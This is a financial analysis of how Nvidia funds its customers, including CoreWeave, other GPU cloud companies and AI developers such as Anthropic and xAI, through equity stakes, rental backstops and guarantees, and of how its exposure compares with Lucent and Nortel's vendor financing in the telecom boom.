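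On January 26, 2026, CoreWeave (2026) and Nvidia announced that Nvidia had bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares at $87.20 each. Before the purchase, Nvidia owned 6.3% of CoreWeave and was its third-largest shareholder, BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported. Its stake afterward was about 9%, according to techdatorom. Nvidia paid for all 22,935,780 shares at once, and unlike the OpenAI plan of September 2025, the investment did not depend on how many chips CoreWeave installed.

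The companies also agreed on a plan for CoreWeave to build more than 5 gigawatts of data centers by 2030 with Nvidia's technology. According to Davis Polk's *CoreWeave $2 billion equity raise and collaboration framework with NVIDIA*, a notice from CoreWeave's lawyers, the collaboration includes using Nvidia's "financial strength" to obtain land, power and buildings faster. CoreWeave would also be among the first to install new Nvidia products. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026) called the investment the latest example of circular financing.

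Nvidia's $2 billion would pay for less than 1% of the planned 5 gigawatts. At the $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt that Nvidia estimated for Ohio, the full plan would cost $250 billion to $300 billion. Lenders and customers have to supply nearly all the rest.

### An example of leverage

Suppose Nvidia buys $2 billion of new shares in a GPU cloud company, which uses that equity to support $8 billion of borrowing. The company spends $7 billion on Nvidia systems and $3 billion on power equipment, installation and other costs. These figures are invented, but the chips' share of the cost is close to estimates for OpenAI's data centers.

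Nvidia invests $2 billion and books $7 billion of revenue. At a 75% gross margin, the systems cost it $1.75 billion to make, so it ends up with the shares and $3.25 billion more cash than it started with. The chipmaker in the earlier AI lab example ended up with less cash, and the lenders' money accounts for the difference.

The lenders also bear most of the risk. If the company fails before repaying anything and its assets sell for $5 billion, the lenders lose $3 billion. Nvidia loses its $2 billion stake but keeps the cash from selling the chips, so it is still $3.25 billion ahead. If Nvidia has also promised to rent unsold capacity, it takes on more of the risk.

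The company's own margin for error is thin. The table shows its first year, in billions of dollars, assuming it can charge $3 billion a year for all its capacity, spends $700 million on running costs and repays the loan in five equal instalments.

| What happens | Rent from customers | Rent from Nvidia | Running costs | Loan and interest | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capacity sold, interest at 7.25% | 3.00 | 0 | 0.70 | 2.18 | +0.12 |
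| A tenth unsold | 2.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 2.18 | −0.18 |
| A tenth unsold, Nvidia rents it at full price | 2.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.18 | +0.12 |
| All capacity sold, interest at 14.5% | 3.00 | 0 | 0.70 | 2.76 | −0.46 |

A 10% drop in sales would leave the company short of cash. Nvidia can keep the company solvent by renting the unsold tenth for $300 million a year, so a fairly small promise can reassure lenders about a large loan. Higher interest would hurt the company even more than the lost sales.

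The example doesn't show that Nvidia's $2 billion caused $7 billion of chip sales, because another investor might have bought the same shares. CoreWeave could raise money from other investors in 2026. In the third quarter alone it raised about $4.2 billion from convertible notes, which are debt that holders can exchange for shares, according to Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. That was more than twice Nvidia's January investment. Nvidia's backing may have helped CoreWeave get better terms, but it probably made more difference in 2023, when CoreWeave was small and few lenders had accepted AI chips as collateral.

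CoreWeave expects to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, more than in the example. If chips account for the same share of the cost as in the estimates for OpenAI, roughly $22 billion to $27 billion of that will go to Nvidia systems, at least eleven times what Nvidia invested in January.

### What Nvidia has promised to rent

In its report for the quarter to July 26, 2026, Nvidia listed $29 billion of cloud service agreements. Nvidia says the agreements supply computing for its own research, including its Nemotron models and self-driving software. It plans to use this capacity whether or not other customers want it, and some of it may come from hyperscalers. The $29 billion is therefore not a measure of what Nvidia might have to pay for capacity that GPU cloud companies can't sell.

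Nvidia's newer promises to rent capacity until someone else takes it are a separate $36 billion, which brings its total cloud commitments to $65 billion, with payments running into the 2030s. Nvidia doesn't name the providers for either set of commitments, so its accounts don't show how much of the money could go to CoreWeave.

The $29 billion has grown slowly. *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, an online summary of an earlier filing, lists $26 billion in multi-year cloud commitments nine months earlier. Most of the overall growth has come from the $36 billion of newer agreements. In return for taking on the risk, Nvidia may receive a share of what the cloud companies earn from other customers if the agreements' conditions are met.

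Nvidia has also signed about $20 billion of data-center leases, most of them lasting around 15 years, that it expects to hand over to other companies. Nvidia is the tenant on these leases rather than the guarantor, so it owes the rent on any lease that nobody takes over.

Renting back chips it has sold makes Nvidia's profits look better early on, because the sale comes before the rent. Nvidia could instead keep some systems and pay only to make and run them, which would probably be cheaper over their lifetime. But it would need its own buildings and power, and would have no sale to report.

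These commitments are too small to explain Nvidia's growth. Part of the rent pays for electricity and buildings, but even if all $65 billion supported chip sales, it would equal less than five months of sales to GPU clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises at the October rate. The commitments are significant compared with Nvidia's research budget, though. The $8 billion due in the year to January 2028 under the $29 billion of agreements is more than a quarter of Nvidia's annual research and development spending at the mid-2026 rate.

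### Nebius, IREN, Lambda and Nscale

Nvidia has made similar deals with several of CoreWeave's competitors. In March 2026 it agreed to invest $2 billion in Nebius, an Amsterdam-based GPU cloud company. Like CoreWeave, Nebius can use the cash to support borrowing as soon as it arrives.

In May 2026, IREN, a former bitcoin miner, instead gave Nvidia the right to buy up to 30 million of its shares at $70 each over five years. IREN receives nothing until Nvidia buys shares, and would receive $2.1 billion if Nvidia bought them all. Nvidia will presumably buy only if the shares trade above $70, so it can profit if IREN does well without risking money beforehand. The right is a weak form of customer funding because IREN gets the cash only if it is already doing well.

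Nvidia's accounts show that it received such rights, known as warrants, from public companies in the July quarter, though the accounts do not name IREN. The warrants would let Nvidia buy $4.8 billion of shares and were worth $824 million at the end of the quarter. Nvidia has deferred most of that benefit rather than booking it as profit immediately.

In September 2025 The Information reported that Nvidia, already a Lambda shareholder, would rent 10,000 of its own GPUs from the company for $1.3 billion over four years. That comes to about $3.70 per chip per hour, whether or not Nvidia uses the chips. The commitment is firmer than Nvidia's backstop for CoreWeave, because Nvidia pays Lambda even when other customers want the chips. Nvidia also gets computing capacity it can plan around, so the deal is easier to defend as an ordinary purchase.

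Nvidia said in September 2025 that it would invest £500 million in Nscale, a British company then little more than a year old. A landlord building for such a young tenant has good reason to want a guarantee. Nvidia does not name the GPU cloud companies whose leases it has guaranteed, so its accounts don't show whether Nscale is one of them. The guarantees Nvidia had made by July last five to seven years, far less than the 20 years in Ohio, and shrink as the tenants pay rent.

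### Are the contracts strong enough to carry the debt?

Supporters of these companies answer that large, solvent customers have already agreed to pay for the computing. On March 31, 2026, Meta committed to pay CoreWeave about $21 billion for computing until 2032, according to a CoreWeave filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. Meta pays for computing from its very profitable advertising business and does not need Nvidia's money. CoreWeave also expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results, Dina reported. That is more than four times what Nvidia invested in January.

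Other customers also appear to be waiting. In August, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that rental prices for Nvidia's newest chips were "setting new highs" and that older chips were renting at prices last seen years before (Fortune, 2026). Higher rents also make the chips better collateral.

CoreWeave has also become less dependent on a single customer. According to Alpha Spread, a site for investors, no customer made up more than 35% of its backlog in November 2025, down from 85% at the start of that year, and companies with investment-grade credit ratings made up more than 60%. Meta had ordered another $14.2 billion of computing in September 2025, so its two orders come to at most 27% of the September 2026 backlog.

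If CoreWeave's mix of customers has not changed, those without investment-grade ratings could account for as much as $53 billion of its backlog, more than its entire debt of about $46.9 billion. OpenAI is probably the largest of them, with contracts that Particle.news put at roughly $22.4 billion in 2025. OpenAI relies on money from investors, including Nvidia, to pay many of its bills. If it stopped paying CoreWeave, Nvidia could lose money on its shares in both companies and might also have to rent some of the unused capacity.

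Contracts can also fail before any rent comes in. CoreWeave lost its contract with Poolside after the startup could not raise enough money. Construction delays can hold up payment even when the customer has the money. Meta's payments depend on CoreWeave delivering the computing and keeping it available, and in late 2025 a developer's delays in finishing data centers forced CoreWeave to postpone some of its spending.

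The bigger problem is that CoreWeave can lose money even when its customers pay on time. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 168% to $3.66 billion, but its operating income was only $207 million, about a quarter of the $846 million it paid in interest. It lost $709 million that quarter. Dina quoted an analyst who called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business".

Some of this is normal for a fast-growing company. CoreWeave pays interest on chips and buildings before all of them bring in revenue, and its losses could shrink as more data centers open. Interest fell slightly as a share of revenue, from about 25% in the second quarter to 23% in the third. But the $132.5 billion backlog is revenue, not profit. To earn it, CoreWeave still has to buy many of the chips it needs, and it must pay for power, buildings and staff before anything is left for its lenders.

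Lenders seem to trust CoreWeave's customers more than CoreWeave itself. In November the company was preparing a loan backed by customer contracts, and it expected the loan to get an investment-grade rating. Early talks pointed to a yield of 7% to 7.5%, about half what investors were demanding on its unsecured bonds. By comparison, Nvidia had borrowed for five years at about 4.6% in June. CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said the company did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at the parent level through 2027 "at current yields".

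Meta's order and the prepayments are good evidence that customers want the computing and can pay for much of it without Nvidia's help, but they give CoreWeave less protection against high borrowing costs. If the average interest rate on its existing debt rose by one percentage point, CoreWeave would pay about $470 million more a year, which is more than half of its annualized third-quarter operating income.

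## Other AI developers, and the total in Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October 25, 2026, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*). OpenAI and the GPU cloud companies received part of the money, and the rest went to other AI developers, technology partners and suppliers, and funds that finance data centers. Some of these companies buy large numbers of Nvidia chips and others buy almost none, so the total is only a rough guide to how much of Nvidia's revenue depends on its own money.

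### Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a three-way deal with Nvidia and Microsoft in November 2025. Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and planned to use up to 1 gigawatt of Nvidia systems.

Nvidia's money returns to it less directly in the Anthropic deal than in the OpenAI plan, because Anthropic pays Microsoft, which buys the chips. Even if only half of the $30 billion reached Nvidia, that would be one and a half times its maximum investment.

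The deal probably created fewer chip sales than these sums suggest. Microsoft can pay for chips with money from its other businesses and could have rented the same capacity to someone else. Anthropic also had other sources of money. It raised $30 billion in February 2026, in a round that included part of the Nvidia and Microsoft investments, so Nvidia supplied at most a third of that round.

The investment may have done more to influence which chips Anthropic uses. Anthropic also trains its models on chips designed by Google and Amazon, and a month before the Nvidia deal it announced plans to use many more of Google's. Any work that Nvidia took from those two companies would raise Nvidia's sales but not total demand for AI chips.

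### xAI, Safe Superintelligence and smaller developers

A plan to supply chips to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was more directly circular. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that a separate company would raise up to $20 billion, including up to $12.5 billion of debt, to buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI for five years. Nvidia would invest up to $2 billion. Because the separate company would have no other business, nearly all of Nvidia's investment would return to Nvidia as revenue, along with up to nine times as much from other investors and lenders.

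In January 2026 xAI announced it had raised $20 billion from investors including Nvidia. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI a month later. SpaceX earns money from launches and satellite internet, so it depends less on investors than xAI did on its own.

Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence in July 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had started the company two years earlier, planning to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. Under that plan, the company has no customers to help pay for its computing, so investors must pay for every chip it uses. Safe Superintelligence was using Google's chips in 2025, so Nvidia may also have hoped to win its business.

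Nvidia has backed several smaller developers too. In the fall of 2025 it joined a €1.7 billion funding round for the French company Mistral and led a $2 billion round for Reflection AI, an American startup that builds open-weight models. In March 2026 it invested in Thinking Machines, which planned to install at least 1 gigawatt of Nvidia systems. At the $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt that Nvidia estimated for Ohio, this would cost at least 25 times the $2 billion that Thinking Machines raised in its first round in 2025. Nvidia will therefore make most of those sales only if other investors, lenders or a cloud company provide the money.

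### Investments in partners and suppliers

In late 2025, Nvidia also announced investments totaling $8 billion in Intel, Nokia and Synopsys. The table lists these companies alongside the two larger AI developers.

| Company | When announced or reported | Nvidia's investment | What the company does with Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | November 2025 | Up to $10 billion | Rents them from Microsoft |
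| xAI | October 2025 | Reportedly up to $2 billion | Rents them, under the reported plan, from a company set up to buy them |
| Intel | September 2025 | $5 billion | Designs processors that work alongside them |
| Nokia | October 2025 | $1 billion | Adapts mobile-network software to run on them |
| Synopsys | December 2025 | $2 billion | Adapts chip-design software to run on them |

Intel is closer to a supplier than a customer, because it agreed to make processors that Nvidia would build into its own systems. Synopsys sells design software to chipmakers, including Nvidia. Both may use some Nvidia chips, but neither needs nearly as many as an AI developer does.

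Nokia is a less clear case. If mobile operators buy its new equipment, Nokia will need Nvidia processors for it. But the operators would pay for that equipment with money from their customers' phone bills, and Nvidia's $1 billion would mostly have paid for development.

Nvidia may put more money into suppliers. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts in November that suppliers "are working feverishly to build more" and might need capital, Osmonbekov reported. Such investments increase the number of chips Nvidia can make rather than the number its customers can afford. They make sense only if Nvidia expects demand to exceed supply, and demand is so high partly because Nvidia supports its customers.

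### What Nvidia has bought and how it paid

Nvidia reported $17.4 billion of net additions to its stakes in private companies in the year to January 2026, up from $1.3 billion the year before, according to *Non-marketable Equity Securities*, a note to its accounts. Including infrastructure funds, the total for the year was $17.5 billion. This excludes Nvidia's $8 billion of investments in Intel, Nokia and Synopsys, which are listed companies.

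Nvidia then spent $42.4 billion on shares in the six months to July 26, 2026, more than twice what it put into private companies in the whole previous year. Judging by its quarterly report, about $31 billion, or nearly three-quarters, went into private companies. Roughly $3 billion went to what Nvidia calls infrastructure financiers, which put money into data centers and equipment. The remaining $8 billion or so went into listed companies, including CoreWeave.

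The infrastructure financiers are a small part of the total, but they can raise far more than Nvidia gives them. Nvidia doesn't control them, so it leaves their debts off its balance sheet. For some of them, it discloses the most it could lose, which it put at $4.7 billion in total, including money it has promised but not yet paid.

By July 26 Nvidia held $51.2 billion of non-marketable securities and $42.8 billion of marketable equity, or shares in listed companies. It recorded another $5.0 billion of listed shares under "other assets" because it cannot sell them yet, in some cases not until December 2027. These holdings totaled about $99 billion, or 31% of Nvidia's total assets, up from 19% six months earlier.

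New purchases were the main reason for the growth in the private stakes, as the table shows.

| Stakes in private companies, six months to July 26, 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Value at the start | 22.3 |
| Net additions | +31.0 |
| Increases in value | +7.5 |
| Moved to other lines, mainly because companies went public | −12.7 |
| Write-downs | −0.2 |
| Value at the end | 47.9 |

The other $3.3 billion of non-marketable securities was Nvidia's stake in the infrastructure financiers.

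The $42.4 billion of purchases equaled 57% of the $74.4 billion in cash that Nvidia's operations brought in over those six months. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia's free cash flow is enough to cover this kind of spending. He is right if only the investments are counted. After spending $4.4 billion on property, equipment and intangible assets, Nvidia had about $70 billion left, well above the cost of the shares.

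But Nvidia also spent $39.0 billion buying back its own shares and $6.3 billion on dividends. Together with the investments, that came to nearly $88 billion, about $18 billion more than its free cash flow. It raised $24.9 billion from bonds in June and $7.2 billion by selling shares in other companies. Nvidia could have avoided the shortfall by buying back fewer of its own shares, so it did not need to borrow to invest. If its cash flow falls, though, it will have less money to divide between startups and shareholders who have come to expect buybacks.

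### How much of Nvidia's profit comes from its stakes

Nvidia's gains on shares added $23.7 billion to its profit in the six months to July, about 17% of its income before tax. More than half came from listed shares that Nvidia still held at the end of the period, so it could lose those gains if stock prices fell. The gains then shrank quickly. The table shows the figures by quarter.

| Quarter to | Gains on shares | Share of income before tax |
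|---|---|---|
| April 26, 2026 | $15.9 billion | 23% |
| July 26, 2026 | $7.8 billion | 11% |
| October 25, 2026 | $1.8 billion | About 2% |

The last percentage is an estimate based on the sum of the gains and Nvidia's operating income for the quarter, which was $77.5 billion. Over the nine months, the gains made up about 12% of income before tax.

The October figure would have been higher without a $1 billion loss on private stakes, which was small relative to the size of the holdings. Three months earlier, Nvidia had raised the value of those stakes by $4.8 billion after write-downs.

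Increases in the recorded value of Nvidia's private stakes deserve some suspicion because Nvidia often takes part in the funding rounds that set the prices. If it buys new shares in a startup at twice the old price, it will usually raise the value of its older shares too, and so report a profit based on a price it helped negotiate. This can have inflated its accounts only to a limited extent. By July it had accumulated $9.1 billion of unrealized gains on private stakes recorded at $47.9 billion, so most of that value was what Nvidia had paid.

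Nvidia's operating income, which excludes these gains, more than doubled in the year to the October quarter, so its growth does not depend on them. But an investor who looked only at net income would have seen profit grow just 9% between the July and October quarters, while operating income grew 22%. The fall in investment gains accounts for most of the difference.

### How much revenue the investments support

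Nvidia's share purchases equaled 24% of its revenue in the six months to July. In the October quarter it spent another $15.7 billion, or 14% of revenue, which brought the nine-month figure down to 20%. That figure doesn't measure how much of Nvidia's revenue is its own money coming back.

Some of the money Nvidia invests goes to companies that buy few or none of its chips. An AI developer also has to pay its staff, and if it rents its computing, the cloud company keeps part of the rent. When Nvidia buys existing shares from another investor, the startup gets none of the money. The money that does return to Nvidia may take a year or more, and by then Nvidia's revenue may be much larger.

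The ratio can also be too low, because a company may use Nvidia's investment to attract other investors and to borrow. It leaves out both Nvidia's $118 billion of guarantees and the computing that Nvidia has promised to rent from GPU cloud companies. The rental commitment fell from $36 billion in July to $32 billion in October, perhaps because other customers had taken some of the capacity.

The total also excludes credit to customers. At the end of July, customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion, up from $40.7 billion three months earlier. The amount grew much faster than Nvidia's sales, rising from 45 days of revenue in April to about 60. At 45 days, customers would have owed about $15 billion less, which is close to what Nvidia spent on shares in the whole October quarter.

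This may have an innocent explanation. Nvidia gives some financially strong customers longer to pay for large data centers, and a company that ships more late in a quarter will also be owed more when the quarter ends. Five direct customers owed 70% of the total, and Nvidia's direct customers include server makers and distributors as well as AI companies. Other customers paid Nvidia $15.6 billion in advance in the six months to July, about twice as much as a year before.

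A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on assumptions. Suppose three-quarters of the $58.1 billion went to companies that use AI chips, those companies spent half of that money on computing, and 60% of this spending reached Nvidia. About $13 billion would have come back to Nvidia, or 4% of its revenue for the nine months. If each dollar going to those companies instead led to $3.50 of chip purchases, the ratio NewStreet Research estimated for the original OpenAI plan, the investments would have supported about $153 billion of sales, or 52% of revenue.

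The second figure is too large to be a believable estimate of the sales that Nvidia's investments caused. It exceeds Nvidia's entire sales to GPU clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises over the period, which were about $120 billion, so the investments would have had to cause all of those sales and some of the hyperscalers' purchases. The hyperscalers mostly pay from their own profits, although they buy some of their chips to serve AI developers that Nvidia has funded.

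Other investors also supply much more money than Nvidia does. Nvidia added a net $31 billion to its private stakes in the six months to July, which would be at most 8% of the $400 billion or more of AI venture funding that Kress reported for roughly the same period. Nvidia's money may matter more than that share suggests if other investors follow its lead, but they were willing to take most of the risk.

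The share of revenue that Nvidia's investments have created so far is therefore probably much closer to the 4% than to the 52%. The guarantees could raise that share later, since the first Ohio data center is not due to open until 2028.

Nvidia could narrow the range considerably. It acknowledges in its annual report that some of the AI developers it backs buy its products, directly or through cloud providers, but doesn't disclose how much they buy. Nvidia would know its direct sales to them exactly. Its indirect sales are harder to measure because a cloud provider can use the same chips for many customers, but Nvidia has already made a rough estimate for one developer, almost certainly OpenAI.

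### What a slump would cost

If AI spending falls, Nvidia could lose chip sales and see its stakes lose value at the same time. Kisner described the company as "kind of double exposed." Lost sales are the larger risk. If the $99 billion of stakes that Nvidia held in July lost half their value, the loss would be about $49 billion before tax, or three-quarters of its net income for the October quarter. That loss would happen once and use no cash. A lasting 20% fall in sales from the October level would reduce gross profit by about $69 billion every year.

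Nvidia would find it hard to sell its stakes to make up for lost revenue. At least $88 billion of the $99 billion was in private holdings or listed shares that it could not yet sell. Some of those restrictions were short-term, but if Nvidia sold its stake in a company during a slump, it would probably alarm that company's lenders and other shareholders.

Nvidia has also made much larger commitments to its suppliers than to the startups it backs. Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the July quarter. Of that, $92 billion falls due by January 2027 and another $175 billion in the following two years. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these orders. If its customers stopped buying, it would have to pay for parts it no longer needed under the orders it could not change, while also losing money on its investments and guarantees.

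Kisner expected Nvidia to continue investing in the industry with "a little more conservatism" under Kress, who was briefly interim chief executive in November. The October quarter's $15.7 billion already fits that description, since the average for the previous two quarters was $21.2 billion. Kisner also said Nvidia had "all kinds of incentives" to keep spending, because shareholders had benefited greatly from its growth. Nvidia's market value had by then fallen to $3.7 trillion from more than $5 trillion.

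## Lucent, Nortel and AMD: other suppliers that funded their buyers

Between about 1998 and 2001, Lucent, Nortel and Cisco lent billions of dollars to new telephone and internet companies that bought their equipment. Many of those companies went bankrupt, and Lucent's revenue fell by more than half in two years. Relative to its revenue, Nvidia has promised slightly more credit than Lucent had in 2000, but it earns far more cash and makes most of its sales to companies that need no help paying. Its competitor AMD supports a customer differently, by giving OpenAI AMD shares as OpenAI buys AMD chips.

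### The telecom lenders

Lucent, which AT&T spun off in 1996, made switches and optical equipment for phone networks. It sold to established companies such as AT&T and Verizon, and to new carriers trying to compete with the local phone companies. The new carriers had to build networks before they had many subscribers, so they depended on investors and lenders.

Some customers would consider a bid only if the supplier arranged long-term financing, according to Lucent Technologies' *Form 10-K* (2001), its annual report to regulators. By September 30, 2000, Lucent had promised $6.7 billion in loans and $1.4 billion in guarantees, a total of $8.1 billion. Customers had used only $2.0 billion of this. Lucent also sold loans to banks and other investors when it could, so the $2.0 billion understates how much equipment it had financed.

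Tomasz Tunguz, a technology investor, compared Lucent with Nvidia in 2025. He wrote that Nortel had extended $3.1 billion in customer financing, with $1.4 billion outstanding, and that Cisco had promised $2.4 billion in customer loans.

### From tighter credit to lost sales

The lending worked only while other investors kept funding the carriers. According to Tunguz, the carriers could still raise billions of dollars in January 2001 but nothing by April. Many had the same business model, and together they had built far more than the market needed. Without new money, they couldn't repay their loans or order more equipment. Tunguz counted 47 bankruptcies among the new local carriers from 2000 to 2003.

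One of them was Winstar, to which Lucent had committed $2 billion. Lucent refused it a final $90 million, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. One.Tel, for which Lucent had almost finished building a mobile network, failed the next month. These two companies and one other customer accounted for about $1.3 billion of the $2.2 billion that Lucent set aside for bad debts that year.

A downgrade of Lucent's credit rating in February 2001 then made the problem worse. Lucent had helped set up a trust in September 2000 to buy some of its customer loans, but after the downgrade it could not sell any more loans to the trust. It had to keep loans it had planned to sell, just as borrowers were failing. It also still bore risk on the loans it had sold, because its own insurance subsidiary covered them. By September 2002 the trust held about $350 million of loans to five borrowers, all in default,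 though an outside insurer owed Lucent most of the loss.

Lucent also became more selective about lending, which reduced its sales before the largest defaults. Its revenue in the last quarter of 2000 was 26% lower than a year earlier, and its finance chief, Deborah Hopkins, listed stricter vendor financing among the causes, according to InternetNews' *10000 jobs cut at lucent*.

The table shows what happened to Lucent's business, excluding most of the operations it later sold or spun off.

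| Year to September 30 | Revenue | Gross margin | Set aside for bad debts | Cash from operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $27.0 billion | 48.0% | $0.1 billion | −$1.6 billion |
| 2000 | $28.9 billion | 40.5% | $0.5 billion | −$0.7 billion |
| 2001 | $21.3 billion | 9.7% | $2.2 billion | −$3.4 billion |
| 2002 | $12.3 billion | 12.6% | $1.3 billion | −$0.8 billion |

Tunguz describes a steeper fall in revenue, from $37.9 billion in 1999 to $11.8 billion in 2002, but his two figures don't cover the same businesses. The $37.9 billion appears to include operations that Lucent later sold or spun off, while the $11.8 billion matches the combined revenue of its two main divisions alone. Lucent Technologies' *Annual Report 2002* (2002) gives more consistent figures, in which revenue peaked in 2000 and fell 57% in two years. A small part of that drop came from the sale of Lucent's optical-fiber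 business, which had brought in $2.0 billion in 2001.

Lucent's losses came more from falling sales than from bad debts. It set aside $3.5 billion for bad debts in 2001 and 2002, while its gross profit over those two years was almost $20 billion lower in total than if it had stayed at the 2000 level. Some of that drop came from writing down unsold stock, but most came from selling much less equipment while still paying for factories and staff.

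Some of Lucent's lost sales came from customers that had not needed loans. About half of the fall in its US revenue in 2001 came from its largest customers, and AT&T alone bought $1.7 billion less. Lucent attributed the rest mainly to the new carriers. In 2002 it estimated that US companies with fixed-line networks had cut their capital spending by about 40%. The established companies could generally still pay, but the industry had more network capacity than it needed, and they probably felt less pressure to expand once the new carriers were failing.

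The US securities regulator, the SEC (2004), also charged Lucent with improperly recognizing about $1.148 billion of revenue at the peak, in its 2000 financial year. Lucent paid $25 million to settle. The $1.148 billion was only about 4% of that year's revenue, so it explains little of the later fall. Tunguz saw no evidence that Nvidia had manipulated its accounts.

### Tunguz's comparison with 2026 figures

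Tunguz calculated that Lucent's $8.1 billion of commitments equaled 24% of its revenue, and that Nvidia's $110 billion of investments equaled 67%. But $100 billion of Nvidia's total was the OpenAI investment, which never became binding. Without it, Nvidia's 2025 commitments equaled about 6% of its revenue, a much smaller share than Lucent's.

This is no longer true. Nvidia's revenue for the four quarters to October 25, 2026 comes to about $362 billion, including the $68.1 billion that Nvidia (2026) reported for the quarter to January 2026. Its guarantees, the closest equivalent to Lucent's commitments, had reached a maximum of $118 billion by then, or 33% of that revenue. The table uses the $28.9 billion that Lucent later reported as its 2000 revenue, which raises Lucent's ratio from Tunguz's 24% to 28%.

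| | Lucent, 2000 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Promised loans and guarantees | $8.1 billion | $118 billion |
| Share of a year's revenue | 28% | 33% |
| Gross margin | 40.5% | 74.8% |
| Cash from operations, as a share of revenue | −2% | 42% (six months to July) |
| Days of revenue that customers owed | 114 | About 60 (July) |
| Two largest direct customers' share of revenue | 23% | 31% (six months to July) |

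A broader measure makes Nvidia look more exposed. The total rises to about $269 billion, or 74% of revenue, if it also includes the $94 billion of marketable equity and non-marketable securities Nvidia held in July, the $25 billion it had then promised to invest, and its $32 billion of remaining commitments to rent computing. This total combines very different risks. Some of the shares are in suppliers and partners such as Intel, and Nvidia has already paid for them, so it would owe nothing more if they lost value.

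Timing makes Nvidia look less exposed than Lucent was. Of Nvidia's $118 billion in guarantees, $105 billion is for OpenAI's Ohio data center and doesn't begin to take effect until 2028. The other guarantees come to about $13 billion, or 4% of Nvidia's revenue, while Lucent's customers had already drawn loans and guarantees worth 7% of its revenue in 2000. But OpenAI's leases last 20 years, so Nvidia is taking on risk for much longer than Lucent, whose customer loans ran for one to 10 years.

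### Margins and cash

Nvidia's high margin limits its loss when a customer fails to pay for chips. Suppose Nvidia and Lucent each sell $100 of equipment on credit and never get paid. Lucent, at its 2000 margin, would have spent about $60 making the equipment and would need about $147 of other sales to earn that back. Nvidia would have spent about $25 and would need about $34 of other sales.

The margin gives less protection on the Ohio guarantee, because any payment would cost Nvidia its full value in cash.

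The difference in cash flow is even larger. Tunguz gives Lucent a small positive cash flow for 2000, but Lucent's later accounts show that its operations used more cash than they produced in every year from 1999 to 2002. It was borrowing while it lent to customers. Nvidia's operations generated $74.4 billion in the six months to July 2026. At that rate, it could cover all $118 billion of guarantees in about ten months, though it would take longer in a slump.

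Nvidia may be more vulnerable through its suppliers. In the quarter to October, its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. The new total is more than four times the cost of the products Nvidia sold over the previous year. Some of the commitments run for years, and Nvidia expects to need the parts because it projects 75% revenue growth in its 2028 financial year, EconoTimes reported. If the growth doesn't come, Nvidia could face costs like Lucent's in 2001, when Lucent took $2.4 billion of inventory charges and spent another $508 million settling purchase commitments with suppliers.

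### Customers and the use of the equipment

Tunguz's best argument for Nvidia is that its biggest customers can easily pay. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta produced $451 billion of operating cash flow in 2024. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion in data-center products Nvidia sold in the October quarter. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, estimated that the major AI labs would contribute about 15% of its data-center revenue in 2026, EconoTimes reported. But Nvidia gives most of its financial support to those labs and to GPU cloud companies, as Lucent gave most of its support to the new carriers.

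But Lucent's two largest customers, AT&T and Verizon, were also large, established companies, and Lucent still lost a great deal of revenue when big customers spent less. A solvent customer is unlikely to default, but it can stop ordering. Nvidia would therefore be in trouble if the hyperscalers decided they had enough chips, even if every company it had funded paid its bills.

The evidence on use of the equipment favors Nvidia. The telecom carriers had clearly built too much, although Tunguz's figure that fiber networks in 2000 used less than 0.002% of their capacity exaggerates how idle they were. It seems to compare actual speeds with what the fiber could theoretically carry, since Tunguz gives it alongside a potential 60,000-fold increase in speed, and one 60,000th is about 0.0017%. By contrast, Tunguz wrote that Microsoft and Amazon were short of AI capacity in 2025. In 2026, Nvidia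 reported supply constraints, and CoreWeave said that rental prices were rising even for older chips.

High use today does not rule out a glut later, because companies are still building rapidly. In a glut, chips would also lose value faster than fiber, which can carry more data as the equipment at each end improves. Tunguz cites estimates that GPUs in AI data centers last one to three years, although strong rents for older chips suggest many remain useful for longer. A short life is bad for anyone who lends against the chips, but it might help Nvidia recover from a slump, since customers would need replacements sooner.

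David Meier, an analyst at The Motley Fool, told Quartz that suppliers' financing of their customers in the internet boom "worked — until it didn't", but that much of the money in AI is equity rather than debt. A startup that has sold shares owes no interest on the money, so it can cut spending and survive while investors are cautious. The carriers couldn't do this because they had loans to repay. GPU cloud companies are more like the carriers, since they borrow heavily against Nvidia's chips.

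Lucent and Nvidia also had different reasons to help their customers. Lucent had to compete with Nortel and Cisco for orders, and generous loans helped it win them. Nvidia leads its market and often can't make enough chips, so it rarely needs to outbid a competitor. AMD trails Nvidia and has to win orders from it.

### AMD's shares for OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, and AMD gave it a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares. OpenAI pays 1 cent for each share, or $1.6 million for all of them. The warrant vests in instalments, the first when OpenAI deploys the initial gigawatt and the rest as its purchases grow. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, rising to $600 for the last instalment, RTÉ reported, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial milestones.

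Before the deal, AMD had 1.62 billion shares and a market value of about $267 billion, or $165 a share. If OpenAI received all 160 million new shares, it would own about 9% of the company.

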